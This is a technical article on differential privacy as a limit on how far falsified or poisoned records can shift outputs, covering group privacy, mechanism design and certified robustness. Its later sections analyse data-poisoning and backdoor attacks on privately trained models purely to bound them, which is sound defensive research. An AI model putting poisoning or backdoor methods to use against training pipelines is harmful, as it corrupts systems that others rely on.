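# Differential privacy as a limit on how far manipulated inputs can shift an output

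## What differential privacy guarantees, and why it also limits a manipulator

Differential privacy is a property of randomised procedures that compute something from many people's data, such as a count, an average or a trained model. A procedure has the property if changing one person's entry barely changes the probability of any result. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) proposed the definition under the name "ε-indistinguishability". The aim was to let the holder of a sensitive database publish facts about a population without exposing the individuals in it. The US Census Bureau later built a variant into its OnTheMap mapping tool. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final guidance on judging such guarantees from NIST, the US standards agency.

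Privacy was the purpose. But a procedure whose results barely depend on any one entry is also hard to steer by faking an entry.

Suppose a town council asks households to report flood damage, and the 400 households with real damage do so. A relief fund pays out if the number of reports the council publishes is above 400. If the council publishes the exact count, one false report raises it to 401 and guarantees a payout.

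Now suppose the council adds random noise to the count before publishing it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 10, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. Its standard deviation is about 14, and it stays within 30 of zero about 95% of the time. The false report still raises the count before noise from 400 to 401, but it changes the probability of any particular published result much less than it would without noise.

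| Published figure is above | Chance with 400 genuine reports | Chance with one false report added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 6.77% | 7.48% | 1.105 |
| 400 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 1.095 |
| 380 | 93.2% | 93.9% | 1.007 |

The faker, who could previously force a payout, can now raise its probability by less than five percentage points. Whatever the threshold, faking can multiply that probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, where 0.1 is the council's ε.

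### The definition

A *record* is one unit of input, here one household's report, and a *dataset* is a collection of records. A *mechanism* is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output; the council's mechanism counts the reports and adds noise. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

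P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of outputs, such as "above 400", "between 390 and 395" or "closer to 400 than to 500". Since D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits decreases in probability as well as increases. When δ is zero, epsilon (ε) is the most that one record can change the natural logarithm of the probability of any set of outputs. An ε of 0.1 lets the probability change by a factor of up to 1.105, an ε of 1 by up to 2.72, and an ε of 8 by up to nearly 3,000, so readers can't judge the strength of a guarantee from the word "private" alone.

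Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) stress in the journal version of their paper that the probabilities in the inequality come only from the mechanism's own random draws. The definition assumes nothing about where the data came from, which datasets are likely, or whether the people in them told the truth. It does require the mechanism to use randomness, unless the mechanism ignores its data altogether. If a procedure without randomness gives different outputs for two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a single record at a time must change the output at some step. At that step some result goes from impossible to certain, which is how the council's exact count violates the definition.

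Delta (δ) is an additive allowance on top of the epsilon factor. If δ is positive, a result that was impossible on one dataset may have a probability of up to δ on its neighbour. For example, a mechanism could go through a dataset and publish each record in full with probability δ. Adding one record shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε equal to zero, but on a dataset of n records it exposes nδ people on average. This is why Dwork and colleagues want δ to be much smaller than 1/n. The Laplace count has a δ of zero.

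### Why Laplace noise works

The height of the council's noise curve at distance d from its centre is proportional to e^(−d/10). For any published figure t, the distances from t to 400 and to 401 differ by at most 1, so the heights of the two curves at t differ by a factor of at most e^(1/10). At t = 390, for example, the heights are 0.0184 with the honest data and 0.0166 with the false report, a ratio of 1.105. The probability of a set S is the area under the curve over S, so the bound on the heights at every point also applies to the probability of S.

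For other statistics the council needs to know the *sensitivity*, the largest change that one record can cause in the statistic before noise is added. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. A count has sensitivity 1, so ε = 0.1 gives the scale of 10. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the noise is relatively smaller for larger counts. Its standard deviation of about 14 is 3.5% of a count of 400 but 0.035% of a count of 40,000.

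Suppose instead that the council publishes the total damage in pounds. If a household can claim any sum, the sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of Laplace noise is enough, so limiting a liar's influence depends as much on capping claims as on adding noise. With claims capped at £50,000, the sensitivity is £50,000 and the noise has a scale of £500,000.

### Adding a record or replacing one

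Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two ways. Add/remove neighbours are identical except that one has an extra record. Replace neighbours have the same number of records, but the contents of one record differ. Someone who submits a fake extra report adds a record, while someone who alters a genuine report replaces one.

Depending on the statistic, replacing one record can have the same effect as removing one and adding another, which doubles the ε. Switching a "damaged" report to "undamaged" changes the flood count by 1, the same as deleting it. But suppose the council publishes separate noisy counts for minor and severe damage. Moving a household from "minor" to "severe" lowers one count and raises the other, so at ε = 0.1 the permitted factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22. In the founding 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues defined neighbouring datasets as differing by one replacement, which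 gave such a table of counts a sensitivity of 2. In the journal version they changed the definition to one addition or removal, and the sensitivity became 1.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) state that, for mechanisms in general, an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replace guarantee of 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. They point out that most software libraries report the add/remove figure. They also trained models on pairs of datasets in which a specially crafted record replaced an ordinary one, and measured how well an observer could tell which dataset a model came from. The leakage could exceed what the add/remove figure allows, but stayed consistent with the replace figure. Anyone worried about altered records therefore needs to know which figure a vendor is quoting.

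Add/remove adjacency matches the situation of a person deciding whether to opt out, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) notes, but it also requires the mechanism to protect the size of the dataset.

### Nothing computed later can loosen the bound

The relief fund sees only a noisy figure, not the households' reports, and applies a rule to that figure to make its decision. A household that files a false report wants to change that decision. A sharp rule such as "above 400" could amplify the false report when applied to the exact count, but no rule applied to the noisy figure can raise the report's influence above the limit set by differential privacy.

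Later processing of the published figure cannot increase a faker's influence beyond the bound. For any later procedure and any set of verdicts the faker would like, let T be the set of published figures that lead to those verdicts. The probability of a welcome verdict is the probability that the published figure falls in T, and the inequality covers T because it covers every set of outputs. If the later procedure makes random choices of its own, the argument works for each possible outcome of those choices and so for their average. Dwork and colleagues call this closure under post-processing. The council may round the figure or replace a negative one with zero, a newspaper may turn it into a headline, and a ministry may feed it into a budget model. One false report still shifts the probability of any outcome of these steps by a factor of at most e^ε.

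However, the later procedure must use only the published output. If the council uses the reports again to publish a second noisy count at ε = 0.1, the two epsilons add up to 0.2, and a single false report can change the probability of a joint result by a factor of up to e^0.2.

### Two adversaries, one inequality

Differential privacy was designed to limit what an adversary can learn about inputs from outputs. Suppose a neighbour knows what every other household reported and wants to know whether Alice reported damage. Two datasets remain possible, one with Alice's report and one without. Any figure the council publishes is at most 1.105 times as likely under one as under the other. If the neighbour initially thought there was a 50% chance that Alice had reported damage, the figure can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%.

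The manipulator works in the opposite direction, changing inputs to steer outputs. The honest dataset and the one containing a false report are neighbours, so the same factor applies. The inequality covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, whether the extra record is Alice's secret or a fabrication.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) draw this consequence for machine learning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Data poisoning means changing training data to alter the model learned from it. Their attacker knows the full training set and the learning procedure, including the distribution of the noise, but does not know the noise actually drawn. The attacker may add, delete or rewrite a limited number of examples. Hiding the drawn noise is essential, because if the faker in the flood case could see that the council had drawn a noise value of −3, four false reports would be certain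 to raise the published figure from 397 to 401.

Differential privacy's guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, an important requirement that some proposals have tried to drop. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell et al., 2024) examines one such relaxation, individual differential privacy, which compares only the dataset actually collected with its neighbours. An agency can then fit the noise to that dataset, and often needs far less of it. The paper shows that an attacker can reconstruct any dataset of more than two records from mechanisms that satisfy this relaxation, however small the claimed ε.

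The relaxation also fails against manipulators. For example, five households rate their damage 0 or 1, and the council publishes the median. If the ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, no single change can move the median, so noise fitted to this dataset is zero and the council publishes exactly 0. If a manipulator changes one 0 to a 1, the median is still 0, but one further change could now move it. The council therefore has to add noise, and a published figure of exactly 0 goes from certain to practically impossible. Full differential privacy rules this out because the inequality must hold between those two datasets, whichever one the council holds.

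An adversary can also combine manipulation with a privacy attack by planting records in a training set so that the trained model leaks other people's data. *Truth Serum* (2022) studies such attacks and notes that training with differential privacy protects a user's data in any dataset, including a poisoned one.

Researchers saw early that differential privacy also limits a manipulator. Dwork and colleagues credit McSherry and Talwar (2007) with the observation that a participant's expected benefit hardly depends on what she enters, which leaves her little reason to lie. *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy* (Mądry, Amini and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, repeats the point. "Little reason" perhaps understates the incentive, since a lie in the flood case still gains almost five percentage points, which is reason enough if the payout is large and lying has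 no downside. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) traces a parallel link, between privacy and statistics designed to withstand bad data, to Dwork and Lei (2009). Researchers still use the connection. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies privacy analyses to attackers who tamper with both training data and test inputs, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) cites several earlier papers that obtain robustness from private learners.

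### What the inequality bounds

The inequality bounds the probability distribution of outputs, not any single output. With 400 honest reports, the council will publish a figure above 430 about one time in forty, and nobody who sees a published 431 can tell whether a false report contributed to it. Laplace noise averages zero, so a false report still raises the average published figure by its full amount, from 400 to 401.

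Differential privacy also does not guarantee accuracy. A mechanism that always publishes the number 7, whatever the data, satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero, and its output is useless even though no manipulator can change it. The inequality limits only how far falsified data can shift the results from what they would otherwise have been. If those results were already wrong, for example because half the households misread the form, the guarantee does not correct them. The factor e^ε also applies to each record, so the limit loosens as the number of false records grows. For someone who sends in twenty false reports, the limit on the change in log-probability is 20ε, which at the council's setting allows a probability to change by a factor of more than seven.

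## Why k changed records cost at most k times epsilon

The definition of differential privacy compares only datasets that differ in one record, so a limit for twenty false reports needs a proof. The proof changes the honest dataset into the falsified one a record at a time and applies the definition to each change.

### A chain of neighbouring datasets

Call the council's 400 honest reports D₀. Add one false report to get D₁, add a second to get D₂, and continue until D₂₀ contains all twenty. That makes 21 datasets, and each differs from the one before it in a single record. Now choose any set S of published figures, such as "above 420". The guarantee applies to each pair of neighbours in turn:

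P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₀) ∈ S]

P[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₁) ∈ S]

and so on up to D₂₀. Substituting the first line into the second gives a factor of e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε) between D₀ and D₂. Each further link contributes another e^ε, so after k links

P[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D₀) ∈ S].

The same argument works from Dₖ back to D₀, so if S has probability p under the honest data and p′ under the falsified data, the natural logarithms of p and p′ differ by at most kε. This bound is the *k-epsilon ceiling*. Privacy researchers call the underlying result *group privacy* because it also covers groups such as a family whose members all answered the same survey. *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) credits the result to the 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues, which also introduced the definition of differential privacy.

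In the flood example, the chance of a figure above 420 is 6.8% with honest data. One false report raises it to 7.5%, a second to 8.3%, and the twentieth to 50%. Each false report multiplies the chance by 1.105, so twenty multiply it by e², or about 7.4.

The proof is short, but a real system may not meet its premises. The guarantee must hold at every dataset in the chain, including intermediate ones that are never submitted, such as those with seven or thirteen false reports. Individual differential privacy is a relaxation that compares only the collected dataset with its neighbours, so it covers just the first step in the chain.

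The mechanism must also stay the same throughout. If the council chooses the noise scale based on the reports, that choice is part of the mechanism, and the guarantee must cover it.

The number k must count the same kind of change as ε. When the manipulator alters existing reports, each step in the chain replaces one record, as in the proof in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (2026). If the quoted ε is for adding or removing a record, each replacement takes two steps, a removal and an addition, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) states explicitly. Twenty altered reports then count as k = 40. If ε applies to a single report and one household files five, that household alone accounts for k = 5.

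The bound holds regardless of how the false records relate to one another. It is the same for twenty people who lie independently as for one organiser who designs all twenty reports together. It holds even if the organiser reads the honest reports first, because the inequality applies to every pair of datasets.

### From ratios to probabilities

A factor of e^(kε) is hard to interpret when it is large, since no probability can exceed 1. Applying the ceiling to the opposite outcome gives a second limit. The chance that the result falls outside S is 1 − p with honest data, and k false records can shrink it by a factor of e^(kε) at most. So 1 − p′ is at least e^(−kε)(1 − p), and p′ can be no larger than the smaller of

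e^(kε) · p and 1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − p).

The first limit is more useful for rare outcomes and small groups. When it exceeds the second limit, the second is tighter, and the second stays below 1 as long as p is below 1.

Applying both limits at every link of the chain, instead of once at the end, gives a tighter limit. *PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) uses this method for systems that publish a statement about private data only when enough records support it. It bounds how quickly the chance of publication can rise as supporting records are added, including records invented by a manipulator. The paper proves that the link-by-link limit is exact, because some mechanism satisfying ε-differential privacy attains it at every number of supporting records.

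The table applies both calculations to an outcome with a 1% chance under honest data, at ε = 0.1.

| Changed records, k | e^(kε) | Limit on p′, applied once | Limit on p′, applied at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.832 |

With ten false records, the manipulator could raise a 1-in-100 chance to 1 in 37. With fifty, the outcome may be more likely than not, and the simple formula provides almost no useful limit.

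The permitted factor grows exponentially with k. It is e at k = 1/ε, which is ten records here, about 20 at 3/ε and about 148 at 5/ε. Takahashi and Hiraoka's result also shows that raising an outcome's chance from p to one half takes at least ln(1/(2p))/ε changed records. For the 1% outcome at ε = 0.1, that is 40 records. A one-in-a-million outcome needs at least 132, so making the target ten thousand times rarer only about triples the number. Raising ε weakens the protection sharply. The minimum for the 1% outcome falls to four records at ε = 1 and to one at ε = 8.

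Because the ceiling rises with the number of changed records, it gives limited protection to systems that are open to the public. The blog post *Differential privacy and data poisoning* considers Netflix's published dataset of about 100 million film ratings from 500,000 users. An average film there has about 5,000 ratings, so 1% of users acting together could submit as many ratings as the film's genuine total. Protecting each user at ε = 0.1 would put the ceiling for that group of 5,000 at 500, which is too high to be useful. The post's main objection to relying on group privacy is that the attacker chooses the size of the group. It assumes that accounts are costly to create, and suggests using other means, such as patterns in account creation, to detect large groups and leaving small ones to differential privacy. That division seems sensible, though it makes the security of the whole system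 depend on the detector.

### The largest change in any outcome

A defender who doesn't know which outcome the manipulator wants can measure the largest change in the probability of any outcome. Statisticians call this the *total variation distance* between the two output distributions. A distance of 0.4 means that the largest such change is 40 percentage points.

The two limits on p′ give a bound on this distance. The first allows a rise of (e^(kε) − 1)p, which grows with p, and the second allows a rise of (1 − e^(−kε))(1 − p), which shrinks with p. The permitted rise is greatest where the two are equal, at p = 1/(e^(kε) + 1). Its value there is

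(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1) = tanh(kε/2).

At ε = 0.1, this limit is 5 percentage points for one false record, 46 for ten and 99 for fifty. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the formula for one record, and Takahashi and Hiraoka state it for k records.

For more than one record, the tanh formula gives a valid upper bound, but it is slightly too high. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact maximum for every k in the setting of language models that memorise training text, where k is the number of copies of a text in the training data. For even k, the maximum is 1 − e^(−kε/2), which gives 39 points instead of 46 for ten records, and 92 instead of 99 for fifty. A count with geometric noise, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise, attains the exact maximum.

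The gap arises because the tanh formula depends only on the total kε, so it allows the probability ratio to jump directly from e^(kε) to e^(−kε) as the output varies. A mechanism whose ratio between D₀ and Dₖ jumped this way would violate the one-record guarantee for at least one of the single-record changes between them.

### When the ceiling is exact

The bound kε can't be lowered in general, because the council's count reaches it. For any threshold t of at least 400 + k, the probability that the published figure exceeds t is ½e^(−(t − 400)/10) with honest data and ½e^(−(t − 400 − k)/10) with k false reports. The second probability is e^(k/10) times the first, which is exactly e^(kε).

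The count also comes very close to the exact limit in the last column of the table. With no false reports, the figure has a 1% chance of exceeding 439.1. Fifty false reports raise that chance to 83.2%, which matches the limit to three digits. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that as ε shrinks with kε fixed, the best possible link-by-link bound converges to the comparison between two Laplace distributions kε apart. With kε = 1, the bound and this comparison already agree to within 0.005 at k = 4. So Laplace noise on a count is close to the worst case for a defender facing many false records, even though it is the standard way to achieve the guarantee.

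Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that the factor of k for groups cannot in general be replaced by √k. A square-root improvement does exist for repeated analyses of the same data. If the council publishes t noisy counts, each with fresh noise, the simple rule adds the epsilons up to tε, but Mądry and colleagues note that the growth is closer to √t times ε if one accepts a small δ. This is because the fresh noise values partly cancel. In the flood count, twenty false reports all push the same count upwards against a single draw of noise, so no such cancellation occurs.

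### When the ceiling is far too high

For some mechanisms, kε greatly overstates how far a manipulator can shift the output. An extreme case uses *randomised response*, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

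Suppose the council applies this procedure only to household number 17 on its register, publishes the answer, and ignores everyone else. The procedure still satisfies the definition for every record. If a manipulator alters fifty records, the ceiling of k times ε is 55, which allows a factor of e^55, a 24-digit number. But the real factor can never exceed 3, and it stays at 1 unless household 17 is among the fifty. The ceiling is a worst case over all mechanisms with a given ε, so a particular mechanism may be much harder to move.

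In more useful examples, each record gets its own noise. Suppose every household randomises its answer at ε = 0.1 before sending it, so that it sends the true answer 52.5% of the time. Fifty households decide to lie about their damage, but their answers still pass through the randomiser. The ceiling is exact for only one outcome, in which all fifty randomised answers match the lies. That outcome is 148 times as likely as it would have been with honest answers, but its probability is only about one in a hundred trillion.

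Typical outcomes move much less, because the fifty separate noise terms partly cancel. The average log-ratio between the two output distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at most ε²/2 per record, or 0.25 for all fifty. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any outcome to 35 percentage points, compared with 92 for a mechanism that reaches the worst-case bound.

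With noise on each record, the number of false records needed to make the outputs easy to tell apart grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) proves such a limit for network data, where each person randomises a list of their own connections. The theorem's constant is very conservative, and the theorem gives no useful limit unless ε is below about 0.0125. The gain also depends on the devices that send false records really adding the noise.

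The generic calculation can also be improved when a mechanism samples records at random. A training procedure might use each record in a given step with probability q, so if m records differ, only about qm of them enter that step. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of calculating the guarantee for such a group. The usual way converts the guarantee for one record, treating the mechanism as a black box, while the other analyses the sampling directly for m records. Under Rényi divergence, which takes a weighted average of the probability ratio instead of its maximum, the black-box conversion multiplies the one-record bound by roughly m^1.58. In several practical settings, including neural network training, the direct analysis gave the same group guarantee with less than a tenth of the noise. It is therefore better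 to analyse the effect of a thousand false records directly if the mechanism's details are known, and to use kε if they aren't.

### Changing the odds and moving the output

The bound of k times epsilon limits how much k false records can change the log-probability of an outcome. It does not limit how far they can move the output itself, although people call both a "shift".

Fifty false reports raise the average of the council's published count from 400 to 450, whether ε is 0.1, ε is 0.01 or no noise is added. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 141, which makes the extra fifty harder to notice in one published figure and less likely to determine whether the count crosses a given threshold. But the noise hides the extra fifty without removing it. If a ministry averages the figures from a hundred towns like this one, each with fifty false reports,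 the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4 at ε = 0.1, and the average is still too high by fifty, or an eighth, even though the guarantee has held in every town.

Because each damage claim is capped at £50,000, k false claims can move the total before noise by at most k times £50,000. Choosing a smaller ε does not lower this limit.

The ceiling can also be too loose to be useful when the harm is small. Suppose a national agency counts three million flooded homes and a manipulator adds 3,000 false ones. At ε = 0.1 the ceiling is 300, so the guarantee allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e^300, a number with 131 digits, which permits practically any change. Yet the count is off by only 0.1%, a small error for a budget that grows in proportion to the count. If a rule instead releases extra money above 3,001,000 homes, the false records decide the result, because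 noise with a standard deviation of 14 is too small to mask 3,000 homes. The ceiling alone therefore doesn't show how large the harm is or how far the average moves. The manipulator's average gain depends on the payoff from each outcome.

### When every record changes

If a manipulator can change all n records, the output ought to change completely. Dwork and Roth give the example of a survey of cancer patients in which healthy teenagers replace every respondent. The share who regularly run three miles should come out differently, so protection has to weaken as more records change. The same inequality applies to twenty invented reports and to twenty reports of houses that really flooded overnight, so a mechanism that barely reacts to the false reports must also barely react to the true ones.

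This bound also limits how informative the output can be when ε is small. Suppose a village has n households, and the council wants a figure that is below n/2 at least 90% of the time if no house flooded and above n/2 at least 90% of the time if every house did. If no house flooded, the figure can have at most a 10% chance of being above n/2. Changing all n records must raise that chance to at least 90%, a factor of at least nine, so e^(nε) must be at least 9. At ε = 0.1, this requires at least 22 households, so in a smaller village no mechanism with this guarantee can distinguish no flooding from total flooding this reliably.

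The loss of accuracy grows when the council asks more questions. Dwork and Roth prove this with a *packing argument*, which uses many datasets whose correct answers lie far apart to show that no single differentially private mechanism can be accurate on all of them. Suppose each of n households answers d yes/no questions on a form, and the council publishes a count of "yes" answers for each question. For each of the 2^d ways to fill in the form, consider the dataset in which all n households fill it in that way, so that every true count is either 0 or n.

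Suppose a mechanism gets all d counts right to within n/2, with a probability of at least one half, on each of these datasets. The sets of acceptable answers do not overlap, because two different forms disagree on some question, and no figure is within n/2 of both 0 and n. Now run the mechanism on one of the datasets. The acceptable answers for the other 2^d − 1 datasets must share whatever probability is left, so at least one of those sets has a probability of at most 2^(−d). On its own dataset that same set must have a probability of at least one half. Only n replacements separate the two datasets, so the k-epsilon ceiling with k = n gives

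½ ≤ e^(nε) · 2^(−d), and therefore nε ≥ (d − 1) ln 2.

With 100 questions and ε = 0.1 per replaced record, n must be at least 687. A council with 400 households therefore cannot meet even this loose standard on every dataset, whatever kind of noise it adds. Laplace noise, for example, fails because one household can change all 100 counts by 1, so each count needs noise with a scale of 1,000, more than twice the number of households.

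Hardt and Talwar (2009), in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, introduced the general form of the argument, which does not require changing every record. They consider d questions whose answers are weighted sums of the data, and pack at least e^d datasets with well-separated answers within d/(2ε) changes of the empty dataset. Suppose a mechanism's output lands near the right answer at least half the time on each of these datasets. By the ceiling, its output on the empty dataset must then land in each of the e^d separate regions with probability at least ½e^(−d/2). These probabilities add up to at least ½e^(d/2), which is impossible when d is 2 or more because the total would exceed 1. The mechanism must therefore make larger errors on at least one dataset. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) extends the argument from weighted sums to questions of any kind.

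Hardt and Talwar also show that their bound is specific to δ = 0. Mechanisms with a small positive δ can answer some of the same sets of questions with less error than is possible when δ = 0.

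## How much expected damage k manipulated records can do

The k-epsilon ceiling applies to the probability of one outcome at a time, but a manipulator's gain often depends on which of many outcomes occurs. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) extended the ceiling to expected gains. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that looks for rules, such as auction rules, that give good results even when participants report whatever suits them. If the rules satisfy ε-differential privacy, k participants who misreport together can multiply their combined expected payoff by at most e^(kε).

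### From probabilities to averages

Suppose the relief fund pays the town £1 million if the council's published count is above 400, a second million if it is above 420 and a third if it is above 440. The expected payout is £1 million times the sum of the three probabilities. At ε = 0.1 and with 400 honest reports, the probabilities are 50.0%, 6.8% and 0.9%, which gives £577,000. One false report can raise each probability, and therefore their sum, by a factor of at most 1.105. In this case it raises the expected payout to £632,000, a factor of 1.096. Twenty false reports raise it to £1.5 million, or 2.6 times the honest figure, while the upper bound is 7.4 times.

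The same reasoning works for any payoff that is never negative, because one can slice such a payoff into thin steps. If g is the payoff from each output, its expected value is the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that g exceeds a:

E[g(M(D))] = ∫₀^∞ P[g(M(D)) > a] da.

For each a, the outputs with a payoff above a form a set, and the k-epsilon ceiling applies to every set. So if D̃ differs from D in k records,

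E[g(M(D̃))] ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(kε) · P[g(M(D)) > a] da = e^(kε) · E[g(M(D))].

Swapping D and D̃ shows that the expected payoff can't fall below e^(−kε) times its original value. For a single record, this rule is equivalent to differential privacy, as Roth (2014) points out in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*. If g is 1 on some set of outputs and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is the probability of that set, and the rule becomes the definition of differential privacy.

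The rule fails for payoffs that can be negative. Roth warns that their expected value can move from zero to a nonzero amount, a change that no multiplying factor can bound. For example, a bet that wins £1 if the count is above 400 and loses £1 otherwise has an expected value of zero with honest data, but 9.5p with one false report.

Noise can make the published count negative, so the limit for non-negative quantities doesn't apply to it. At ε = 0.001, fifty false reports can multiply the average of a non-negative quantity by at most 1.051, but they raise the average count from 400 to 450, a factor of 1.125. Even without false reports, noise with a scale of 1,000 makes the count negative about a third of the time. If the council replaces negative figures with zero, the averages become 735 and 769, and their ratio of 1.046 is within the limit.

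When the payoff has both a minimum and a maximum, false records can also change its expected value by only a limited amount. The integral then runs only from the minimum to the maximum, and at each threshold the probability changes by at most the total variation distance. At ε = 0.1, one false record can therefore change the expected payoff by at most 5% of that range, and ten can change it by at most 39%. This limit does apply to negative payoffs. The bet has a range of £2, so one false report can change its expected payoff by at most 10p.

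### Lying gains little, but so does honesty

Economists call a rule *truthful* if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the other participants report. McSherry and Talwar described differentially private rules as approximately truthful. Avigad's 2008 lecture slides, also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give e^ε − 1 as the most a lie can gain when payoffs are between 0 and 1. That is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, and the total variation argument lowers it to 0.05. The limit holds for every payoff function in that range, so the designer doesn't need to know what anyone wants.

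For a coalition, g is the sum of the members' payoffs. Avigad notes that side payments between members are irrelevant because they leave this sum unchanged.

But if a participant's report hardly affects her payoff, she also gains little by telling the truth. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object that every strategy in such a mechanism is approximately optimal, and that lying can even be the best choice whatever the others do. In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, Chen, Chong and colleagues (2013) add that people may then lie to protect their privacy.

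Nissim and colleagues use a monopolist's price to show how people can gain by lying. In a simple case, a seller asks 100 people how much they would pay for a download, then charges everyone either £5 or £10. Each of them would in fact pay up to £11. The seller uses McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism*, which draws a price at random but favours prices with higher predicted revenue. Each price has a weight of exp(ε × revenue / (2 × sensitivity)), where the sensitivity is £10.

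At ε = 0.1, honest answers give the £10 price a probability of 92.4%. If one buyer claims that she would pay only £6, the predicted revenue falls at £10 but not at £5, which raises the probability of the £5 price from 7.6% to 7.9%. The lie is worth 1.8p to her and costs her nothing, because she can still buy at either price. If all 100 buyers lie in this way, the probability of the £5 price rises to 92.4%, and the seller's expected revenue falls by 44%, from £962 to £538.

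Roth's auction avoids this by selling only to people whose stated value is at least the price, which the seller still draws privately. The buyer who claimed £6 now can't buy when the price is £10, so the lie costs her about 90p on average.

Nissim and colleagues' scheme usually runs the exponential mechanism. With a small probability, it instead picks the outcome without looking at the reports and restricts each participant to the choice that would be best for her if her report were true. In the download example, using this restricted version one time in eight, with both prices equally likely, is enough to make honesty each buyer's best choice. Chen and colleagues point out that such repairs give up differential privacy or need the power to restrict how people use the outcome.

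These remedies also assume that the liar wants the product. Someone who submits false records to sabotage the seller loses nothing by being refused a download, so the only remaining protection is differential privacy's limit on the expected damage those records can do.

### The attacker's expected cost

Ma and colleagues apply the expectation rule to data poisoning. Their attacker changes up to k training records without knowing what noise will be drawn. A function C assigns a cost to every model that training might produce, and the cost is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to minimise the expected cost, J(D) = E[C(M(D))], where M(D) is the model trained on the data D.

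An attacker who wants particular model weights can use half the squared distance from those weights as the cost. One who wants to impose chosen labels on a set of test cases can use the model's average loss on those labels. Both costs are non-negative. An attacker who just wants the model to do badly can use minus its average loss on the correct labels, which is never positive. For a poisoned dataset D̃ with at most k changed records, the paper proves

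J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) if C ≥ 0,

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D) if C ≤ 0.

The inequality for non-negative costs is the lower limit from the previous derivation. When C is never positive, −C measures damage, and the expected damage can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). Multiplying that upper limit by −1 gives a lower limit on J.

It follows that dividing a non-negative expected cost by τ, or multiplying expected damage by τ, takes at least ln(τ)/ε changed records, rounded up.

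| Factor τ | Minimum k at ε = 0.1 | Minimum k at ε = 1 | Minimum k at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 47 | 5 | 1 |

A *backdoor* is a trigger pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, and with clean training data the trigger produces that answer on 1% of inputs. If damage is measured by the trigger's success rate, adding ten poisoned records can raise the expected rate to at most e times 1%, or about 2.7%.

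The limit depends heavily on the choice of cost function. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to the backdoor's failure rate instead. That rate starts at 99% and can fall no lower than 99% divided by e, which guarantees only that the success rate stays below 63.6%. This limit is correct, but far less useful than the 2.7% obtained from the success rate. The theorem limits ratios, and a factor of e is a much larger absolute change from 99% than from 1%. A defender with a cost between 0 and 1 should therefore calculate the limit for both the cost and its complement. For backdoors with a low initial success rate, the success rate gives the better limit until the number of poisoned records becomes large.

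Vos and colleagues also use the theorem to guarantee a minimum expected accuracy of e^(−kε) times the clean accuracy. They trained small private decision trees and calculated this minimum for several shares of poisoned data. On a two-class dataset called MagicTelescope, the results were:

| ε | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed with 0.1% poisoned | With 0.5% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 34.4% | 20.1% |
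| 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

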